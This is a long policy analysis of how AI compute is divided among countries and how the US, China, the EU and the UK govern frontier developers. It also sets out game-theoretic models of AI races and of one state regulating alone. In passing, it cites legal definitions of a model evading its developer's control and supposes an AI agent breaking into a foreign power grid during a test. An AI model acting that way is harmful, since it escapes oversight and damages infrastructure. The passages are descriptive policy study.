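In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI lists G42, an Emirati technology company, as the builder and several American companies as its partners in running the site. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a cluster for OpenAI, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the cluster's owner. The cluster will therefore be in the UAE, but the AI developer using it is American and the chips will almost certainly come from an American company.

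The table applies the two grounds of jurisdiction described earlier, territory and nationality. It shows what each state could order if its own laws gave officials the necessary powers.

| Action | United Arab Emirates | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Send inspectors into the building | Yes | Only with Emirati consent |
| Cut off power or close the site | Yes | No |
| Order OpenAI to stop a training run there | Yes | Yes |
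| Order OpenAI to stop training everywhere | No | Yes |
| Give orders to G42 | Yes | Mostly indirectly, through conditions on chips and partners |
| Stop further deliveries of American chips | Yes, by refusing imports | Yes, by refusing export licences |

Either the United States or the United Arab Emirates could stop an OpenAI training run in Abu Dhabi, but the United States has more power over the company. If the Emirates closed the site, OpenAI could continue with a copy of the model in Texas. An American order would apply to OpenAI in both places, and the company would find it hard to ignore because its headquarters, executives and most of its business are in the United States. Emirati control would matter most if a copy of the weights stayed on local servers after OpenAI had left, because American officials could not enter the building to seize it.

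A data centre that DeepSeek is planning in Inner Mongolia would be much simpler to govern. The Chinese developer is preparing a large order of Huawei chips for the site of about one gigawatt, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. If it goes ahead, the developer, data centre and chip maker will all be in China, so the Chinese government won't need another government's help to inspect the project or stop it.

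Chinese developers also use compute abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about one million of them in foreign clouds, and that the number in foreign clouds will grow to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI notes that US export rules generally permit this kind of remote access. Counting chips by location would attribute this compute to the countries that host the data centres, although the developers who use it are in China.

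### Weighting governance by compute

With rounded shares of 75 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China, 5 per cent for the EU and 5 per cent for everyone else, the compute-weighted average of governance scores is:

average = (0.75 × US) + (0.15 × China) + (0.05 × EU) + (0.05 × others)

If the American score rises by 60 points, the weighted average rises by 45 points (0.75 × 60). The same rise in China's score adds 9 points. If every EU country's score rises by 20 points, the weighted average rises by 1 point, although this European improvement raised the unweighted average nearly seven times as much as the American one did.

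These results depend little on which estimate of compute is right. If the United States had 60 per cent of new compute, as it did in some earlier years, the American rise would add 36 points, and at its 78 per cent share in the first half of 2026, it would add about 47. Doubling the EU's share to 10 per cent would raise the effect of the European improvement from 1 point to 2.

The drawback is that the American score largely determines the weighted average. The United States and China together contribute 46.5 points, based on their scores in the Global Index on Responsible AI. If the EU scores 60 and the rest of the world 30, the total is 51, only two points below the American score of 53. The average can also hide weak governance in China. If China scored zero and every other country scored 80, the result would be 68, which looks reassuring even though developers only about seven months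 behind the frontier would face no limits.

### Is compute the right weight?

Much of the world's AI compute is not used for frontier models. By You's estimate, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. He estimates that these three companies and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of the total. The rest runs things like recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and scientific software. Total compute is therefore only a rough guide to who could build the most capable systems.

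Weighting countries only by the compute they use for training, though this is a more relevant measure of compute, would almost remove China from the average despite its closeness to the frontier. At the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to 1, the United States would have 94 per cent of the two leading states' combined weight and China 6 per cent. The lead in months is closer to what a forecaster needs to know, because compute is only an input.

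Countries' shares of AI compute also change over time. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to one estimate (You), so two-thirds of the compute at the end of the year was less than 12 months old. A later analysis by the same author, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When the stock grows this fast, a country's share of new chips soon becomes its share of all chips.

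US export decisions could also change the shares. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so these exports would more than double Chinese compute from the level ChinaTalk estimated. A forecast for 2030 based on 2025 shares could be badly wrong.

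Released weights create a different problem, because a model can be trained in one country and run in another. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, but running it takes much less, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do so. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 soon after launching the model in July 2026. Heffernan notes that Chinese models often top the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. When an American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers, the compute is American, but the developer made the training and safety decisions in China. Weighting by compute therefore credits the United States with a model that its rules did not shape before release.

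The hardest case for any weighting is a dangerous system that needs only a small share of the world's compute. At the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4, OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents by You's estimate. This is less than the Ulanqab site alone has now, and 0.6 per cent of the compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate for training in the whole of China is similar, at about 128,000 H100-equivalents.

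Matching today's frontier takes far more compute than it did in 2023. Developers with less compute can run fewer experiments, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes as a huge handicap for many Chinese and open-model companies. But xAI was among the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 while using only about 4 per cent of the world total. The EU's 5 per cent would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI had, though it is split among many owners and no European developer could easily combine it.

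If a single AI system could cause the danger, a country's share of the world's compute matters less than whether one of its developers can assemble enough compute to train such a system, in one place or through a cloud provider. Any country with such a developer needs its own governance value. China's developers may be able to train such a system with 10 or 15 per cent of the world's compute, and a third country's developers could eventually do so with less.

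## What the laws of the United States, China, the EU and the UK require

A state profile needs a value for each leading state, and that value depends largely on what the state's laws require of developers. The EU and the UK are useful comparisons with the two leading states, the United States and China, because the EU has the most detailed law on powerful models and the UK tests such models without a law on them. The table compares all four as of December 2026.

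| Question | United States | China | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a frontier developer assess catastrophic risk? | Yes, under state law | No, the compulsory assessment is mostly about content | Yes | No |
| Must an outsider test or audit the model? | Not yet (Illinois requires audits from 2028) | Yes, before public release, mostly for content | Not routinely, but the Commission can run its own evaluation | No, testing is voluntary |
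| Who can stop a model? | No agency has a dedicated power, though the federal government has used export controls | Regulators can suspend a public service | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market | No agency has a dedicated power |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York from January 2027 | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specific to frontier AI |
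| Do the rules cover models used only inside the company? | Yes, in California | No | Partly | No |

### United States

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, so the binding rules come from individual states, especially California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

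- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

Each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. Developers, rather than the state, decide how much risk is too much. The law therefore mostly holds companies to their own promises, and a cautious company can end up with heavier legal duties than a careless one.

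California's law also covers models that only the developer's own staff use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from this internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives officials another source of information. But it gives nobody the power to halt a training run or withdraw a model.

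New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and until then American developers can choose whether to let outsiders check their work.

#### Voluntary federal measures

The main US federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in 2024. If the center finds a dangerous capability, it can tell the company but can't require the company to act.

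In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the order as formally voluntary but says it goes further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the draft. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). Later in June, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, then rescinded the controls at the end of the month. The federal government can therefore sometimes stop a model without a law designed for the purpose, though members of Congress from both parties questioned its legal basis for doing so.

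The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment during training and deployment.
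2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process.

The accord is nominally broader than the Californian law because it includes outside auditors. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Companies can presumably choose their own auditors and decide what to show them. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) adds that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

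The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its four steps into law. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. A law that follows existing practice would meet less resistance from industry, but it would add little safety at companies that already comply unless it let officials punish them for stopping.

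#### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would impose more duties on larger developers. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) summarises these duties using material from the sponsors. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, much as in California, and the very largest would also have to hire independent verification organisations. The Department of Commerce would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

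The biggest change would be the power to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could do this by emergency order after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to intervene earlier, when an auditor finds a gap in a company's precautions. This seems reasonable, because a model can have dangerous capabilities for months before anyone can show that a catastrophe is imminent, and by then someone may have stolen or released the weights. The case for a high threshold for intervening is that halting a training run could cost a developer a great deal, and a Secretary with wide discretion could use the power for political ends. Smaller steps, such as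 an order to fix one problem before training continues, would meet much of Fathom's concern without giving the Secretary an easy way to shut a company down.

An earlier draft of the wider package, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June, included fines of up to $1 million a day. Fines for a year of non-compliance could have reached $365 million, far more than California's maximum for a single violation.

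But a federal law could weaken American governance for a time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the June draft would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said that this would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If the state laws lapsed while the Department of Commerce wrote rules and licensed auditors, developers might briefly have fewer duties than they have now.

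The November 2026 congressional elections improved the bill's prospects. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also reports that Trahan is revising the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

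Even if every Democrat supports it, a bill will need the votes of four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto will require 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican members of the House. If H.R. 9925 does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Other proposals go further. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists. Many of these bills deal with the power to stop a system, the component of governance strength that American law most clearly lacks.

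### China

China has binding rules on what AI systems may say to the public, but most of what it has published on catastrophic risk is guidance.

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that wants to offer a public service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must first carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The measures require AI output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, content that incites subversion, separatism, terrorism or discrimination.

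A technical standard from 2024, since turned into a national standard, describes the assessment in detail. It lists 31 risks, from political subversion to breaches of privacy and trade secrets. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and try at least 1,000 of them on the model, which must answer at least 90 per cent acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The company can test the model itself or hire someone else to do it, and officials then run their own tests before they accept the filing. National standards of this type are formally voluntary, but a company that ignores this one is unlikely to get approval.

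These tests help somewhat against catastrophic risk, since a filter that blocks questions about violence may also block some questions about weapons. But they measure how the model responds to ordinary users, which can differ a lot from what it can do. A model could refuse every forbidden political question and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

China's labelling rules, binding since September 2025, also deal with content. Services must put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. The labels help people recognise synthetic media and officials trace it, but have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

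The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is broader. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives officials a legal basis for future rules on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify what developers must test for or when they must stop. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan. Regulators can suspend a business or revoke its licence, which is a far greater threat to a large technology company than the fine.

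China deals with catastrophic risk most directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which received a new edition in September 2026. The 2025 edition already covered the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the risk that people could lose control of advanced systems. This shows that Chinese officials and standards bodies take these dangers seriously, but the framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law unless another rule contains the same requirement.

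The largest gap is internal use. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without filing anything under these rules.

The Chinese government probably has more power over developers than the legal texts show. It can pressure companies in many ways, and few executives would refuse an order to stop a project on the grounds that the Interim Measures did not cover it. But officials must first know that the project is dangerous, and the gaps in expertise that Delo described make this harder. China may therefore be more able than the United States to stop a dangerous training run, but less likely to recognize the danger in time.

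### European Union

The EU AI Act imposes the most complete set of duties on frontier developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have to meet the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but would be exempt from California's.

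Developers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then.

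The Act does not require outside testing of every model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent evaluation in most cases but allows exceptions, for instance when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. A company can also refuse to sign the code and show compliance in another way, as Meta has chosen to do.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company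 with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

The European Commission's power to stop a model is narrower than its power to fine. It can withdraw a model from the European market, but it can't stop a training run in a Texas data centre. Its influence over American developers depends on how much they want to sell in Europe.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only internally, such as a powerful model that an American company uses to speed up its own research and never sells. The Act generally applies once a developer places a model on the EU market, and it excludes research and development before that point. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, so a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has to assess risks well before release. The preamble exempts some purely internal uses,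 but adds that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations.

In July 2026 the EU postponed another large part of the Act. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers, will now take effect in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay matters to the people these systems affect, but it doesn't change the duties of frontier developers. An index that gave the EU a single score might show a decline in 2026, even though the Commission gained its powers over frontier models that year.

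### United Kingdom

The UK has no law specific to frontier developers. In 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill.

The UK has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers often give the institute access before release, but they are free to refuse or to ignore its findings. Its influence depends on being useful to developers, who learn about weaknesses in their models from specialists, some with access to classified information, and can tell customers that a government has examined the model.

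Britain's existing regulators have considerable powers over how people use AI. Under the Online Safety Act, for example, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine some online services up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue and ask a court to block them. These powers could apply to a chatbot that spreads illegal content, but they would be of little help if the danger came from a developer's internal use of its own model.

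### How the ranking changes

The ranking of the four jurisdictions depends on which part of governance strength the scorer considers. The table gives a rough ranking based on the legal texts.

| What is scored | From strongest to weakest |
|---|---|
| Duty to assess catastrophic risk | EU, United States, China and UK level |
| Officials' right to examine a model | China, EU, United States, UK |
| Power to stop a public service | China, EU, United States, UK |
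| Size of fines | EU, China, United States, UK |
| Coverage of internal use | United States, EU, China and UK level |

The table may be wrong to put the EU ahead on stopping a service, because the United States forced a company to withdraw models in 2026, while the Commission's power is only a few months old. New York's higher fines will move the United States above China in January. The UK comes last or joint last on every row because the table counts only legal powers. If it ranked the practical skill of government testers, the UK might be first.

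Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, uses it internally for six months and then offers it to the public. During those six months, a large Californian developer would have to assess the danger and send summaries to the state, but a Chinese developer would have no comparable duty under the Interim Measures. The Chinese rules are stricter for the public release, because the developer needs approval before launch and can lose it afterwards. The Californian developer would only have to publish a report.

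A single score for each country would hide this difference. California's rules, though weak, are more relevant if the main danger is a model that escapes or helps someone steal its weights before release, while China's power to suspend the service matters more if the danger comes from millions of people having access to the model. A country profile is therefore more useful if it records the components separately, at least for the two leading countries.

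### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while a Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a meeting "in" November.

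An incident channel between the United States and China could be useful even if neither country regulates its developers more strictly. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, Chinese officials might assume that the US government had ordered the attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not announced when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

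Trump said the talks would not slow American development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he did not want to open up American technology to the Chinese. He claimed that the United States led China by at least a year, while the Institute for Progress and Epoch AI estimate a lead of about six or seven months.

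Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a more general report from Xinhua, China's official news agency, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

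If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding goes beyond a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which concerned only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would limit how armed forces use AI but place no duties on the companies that develop it. The evidence for it is one American official's account of a conversation, and there is no sign that either side could check compliance.

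The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough in Shenzhen, though the Chinese side promised more cooperation on AI. Reports of the meeting don't make clear whether the dialogue held its planned November session or whether the incident channel is working. Neither government announced a limit on training, releasing or internally using frontier models.

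Three days before the meeting, the US Department of Commerce had issued a binding rule intended to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule may slow Chinese developers by reducing their access to compute, but it doesn't require developers in either country to make their models safer.

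## Models of what follows when only one leader regulates

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has promised to limit its developers. If one adopted much stricter rules now, it would be acting alone, perhaps for years. Whether this would make the world safer depends partly on how the efforts of separate states combine. Economists have studied the same problem with public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay for them.

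### Three ways of combining efforts

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If each person i contributes an amount xᵢ, the total available to everyone, X, can follow any of these rules:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and so on
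- Weakest link: X = the smallest xᵢ
- Best shot: X = the largest xᵢ

A sea wall follows the weakest-link rule if each landowner builds one stretch, because water comes in at the lowest point. Vaccine research is closer to the best-shot rule, since one laboratory's success can protect everyone and a second vaccine adds much less.

AI presents problems of all three kinds. Fraud committed with AI tools follows the sum rule because it grows with the total amount of badly supervised activity. The weakest-link rule applies to a system that escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a biological weapon, since it could do enormous damage even if every other developer is careful. The best-shot rule applies to protection. The first developer with a safe and very capable system might find and repair flaws in the world's software before attackers can use them, and one such developer would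 be enough if it shared the repairs.

Each rule requires a different way of combining country scores. Suppose state A has three-quarters of the relevant activity and state B has the rest.

| Rule | A scores 80, B scores 20 | Both score 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, as an average weighted by activity | 65 | 50 |
| Weakest link | 20 | 50 |
| Best shot | 80 | 50 |

Both worlds have an unweighted average of 50, but the uneven world does better on fraud and protection and much worse on the danger that a single developer could cause. The best-shot score should be the maximum among only those states that could build the protective system, because a strict state whose developers are years behind the frontier can't supply the protection in time.

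The rule also affects how much a state can leave to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to free ride least under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for another player's shortfall, and most under best shot, where a player can relax and hope that someone else succeeds. Their experiments, in which players took turns, strongly confirmed this prediction.

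This result is mildly encouraging for a state that regulates first. If the danger is a weakest-link problem and both governments see it that way, the second state has a good reason to match the first. But the result assumes that both governments want the public good and gain nothing from doing less except saved effort. A government that expects to gain power by winning a race has another reason to do less.

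*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) applies less extreme versions of these rules to countries. In a "weaker-link" problem, for example, the smallest contribution has the most effect, but larger ones still count. The paper finds that suitable institutions can produce more cooperation and that some of these arrangements enforce themselves without a world government. But its basic model treats the countries as identical, and the United States and China differ greatly in compute and in how close their developers are to the frontier.

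### The risk when one state is strict

Suppose that two leading states each have one developer, and both developers build the system. The strictly governed developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the loosely governed one has a 10 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, and the two developers' failures are assumed to be independent.

The risk is then 1 minus the probability that both developers avoid a catastrophe. With one strict state, it is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8 per cent. The table also gives the risk if the failures overlap or if only the first system matters.

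| Assumption | Neither state strict | Only A strict | Both strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems matter, failures independent | 19% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| Both systems matter, failures overlap | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Only the first system matters | 10% | 2% if A builds it, 10% if B does | 2% |

When failures are independent, A's rules remove 7.2 percentage points of risk, nearly half of what the two states could remove together. A pure weakest-link calculation would count none of this reduction, because B is the weakest link both before and after A regulates. That understates the benefit of A's rules, since B's loose rules don't make A's own system more dangerous.

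In the second row, the developers fail for the same reasons. For example, both might rely on a training method with a hidden flaw, so that A's system would fail only where B's would fail too. A's rules then achieve nothing until B also regulates, as the weakest-link rule predicts. The truth is probably somewhere between the two rows. Frontier developers use many of the same methods, and distillation could pass on flaws as well as abilities from American models to Chinese ones.

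In the first row, averaging gives almost the correct answer. The mean of 2 and 10 per cent is 6 per cent, and multiplying that by two, for the two systems, gives 12 per cent. But this mean covers only the states that build the system, unlike a global average.

The table also leaves out any protection that the first system might provide. If A's system came first and improved the world's defences enough to cut B's risk from 10 per cent to 3, the combined risk would fall from 11.8 per cent to 4.9. People who want a careful state to stay ahead often have this kind of protection in mind.

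#### When only the first system matters

The third row assumes that the first system determines everything that follows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some writers think the first state to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could take over the world. Others doubt this, for example because spies could soon steal the advantage.

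If the assumption is right, the risk depends on whether regulation delays A by more than its lead. Suppose A is six months ahead. If regulation delays it by two months, A still builds the system first, and the risk is 2 per cent. If the delay is nine months, B finishes three months before A, and the risk is 10 per cent.

But the risk would also have been 10 per cent if A had never regulated. In this example, rules that make A lose its lead don't change the risk of catastrophe. Regulation backfires only if B's developer is more dangerous than A's would have been without the rules, or if B's victory is bad for some other reason.

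Let p be the probability that regulation causes A to be overtaken. If B's developer has a 15 per cent risk, the expected risk with regulation is:

risk = (1 − p) × 2% + p × 15%

This is lower than A's unregulated 10 per cent as long as p is less than 8/13, or about 62 per cent. If A's developer is fairly careful, with a risk of 5 per cent before regulation, p must be less than 3/13, or 23 per cent. So the more careful companies are without the law, the less delay the law can cause and still reduce the risk.

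Someone who fears a rival's victory for political reasons can add that harm to the calculation. If B's developer has a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, but A considers B's victory as bad as another 20 points of risk, being overtaken counts as 30 points. A should then regulate only if p is below 8/28, about 29 per cent. Two people who agree on every technical fact could therefore reach different conclusions, depending on how bad they think the other country's victory would be.

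### Racing to the Precipice

So far, the developers' safety levels have been fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams might choose them. Several teams race to build the first AI, which the model assumes will be powerful enough to transform the world. Precautions slow a team down, so each team is tempted to cut them. The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

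*Racing to the Precipice* finds that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it finds that the danger also grows when teams know more about each other.

A small version of such a race shows where these results come from. Each of n teams has a skill level between 0 and a maximum, m, with every level equally likely. No team knows its own skill or any other team's. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

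If a team wins safely, it gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster gives every team 0, so when e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams have the same safety level and one of them adds a tiny amount, x:

1. The team wins 1/n of the time, and in those cases its chance of a safe outcome rises by x. The expected gain is x/n.
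2. Its chance of winning falls by x/m.
3. Each lost victory costs it e × s, because its own victory is worth s on average and a rival's is worth (1 − e) × s.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so x/n = (x/m) × e × s. Rearranging gives:

s = m / (n × e)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum skill | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
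|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% |

The directions of these effects are informative, though the percentages are not forecasts. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so gets less benefit from its own precautions. With less enmity, teams mind losing to a careful rival less. When teams differ more in skill, ability matters more to who wins, so cutting corners helps less.

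Knowing the teams' skill levels changes the race because the leader can work out how much safety it can keep and still win. Suppose two teams with full enmity have skills of 0.7 and 0.4, and both know this. The weaker team may as well drop all its precautions, since it considers losing no better than a disaster. The stronger team can then keep a safety level of only 0.3 if it wants to win, so the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. The average gap between two random skill levels from 0 to 1 is one-third, so the average risk is about 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when neither team knows either skill level.

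This average hides a large difference between close races and uneven ones. If the stronger team is ahead by more than 0.5, knowing both teams' progress makes the race safer, because the leader can see that it has time to be careful. Inspections that reveal this progress could therefore make a race with a clear leader safer and a close race more dangerous.

Real governments are probably somewhere between full knowledge and none. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. They add that two sides could go to war, each expecting to win, a danger the race model leaves out.

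### Putting one team under a law

In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The small version is easy to adapt this way. Team A is in a state that requires a minimum safety level, and team B may be in a state with no such rule.

In one case, two teams don't know their skills, have full enmity and have a maximum skill of 1. Without a law, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If a law makes team A take full precautions, A becomes so slow that team B does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.82. B then wins two-thirds of the time. Only B's wins carry a risk, so the overall risk is two-thirds of 18 per cent, or about 12 per cent.

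So A's law makes the world much safer, partly by making its unregulated rival more cautious, but it also lowers A's chance of winning from a half to a third. A government that mainly wanted to win would therefore repeal the law, though one that cared only about avoiding disaster would welcome it.

The result is very different if both teams know that A is ahead by 0.6. The table shows the effect of requiring a safety level of at least 0.9.

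| Who must meet the requirement | Winner | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | A | 0.6 | 40% |
| A only | B | just under 0.3 | about 70% |
| B only | A | 1 | 0% |
| Both teams | A | 1 | 0% |

When the law binds only the leader, A, it more than erases A's advantage. B can then win with a safety level just under 0.3, so the risk goes up. When the law binds only B, A has enough spare time to take full precautions. An average gives these two worlds the same governance score, although the first is the most dangerous in the table and the second is among the safest.

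A weaker law wouldn't help the leader much, because A already meets any requirement of 0.6 or less, and anything higher lets B win. This result is the strongest formal support for the view that a country shouldn't regulate its frontier developers alone, but it depends on very demanding assumptions: full enmity, perfect knowledge and a rival ready to exploit any delay.

The model also assumes that the leader spends all its spare time on safety, because the model includes no other use for that time. A real company might prefer to increase its profits or extend its lead. Governments may be no different, since Qian got no clear answer in Washington about how large a lead would be enough. If no lead is ever enough, holding back the rival gives the leader more time, but none of it goes to precautions.

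### How to calculate leakage

Overtaking is one way for a rival to undo a state's rules. Leakage is another, and it can happen even if the order of the race never changes. The leakage rate compares the activity that a rule adds abroad with the activity that it removes at home:

leakage rate = increase abroad caused by the rule / decrease at home caused by the rule

Suppose a rule in A prevents 100 risky training runs but causes 30 extra runs in B. The leakage rate is then 30 per cent, and the world has 70 fewer risky runs. In general, the net reduction is the reduction at home multiplied by (1 − leakage rate). A rate above 100 per cent means that the rule has increased the activity worldwide.

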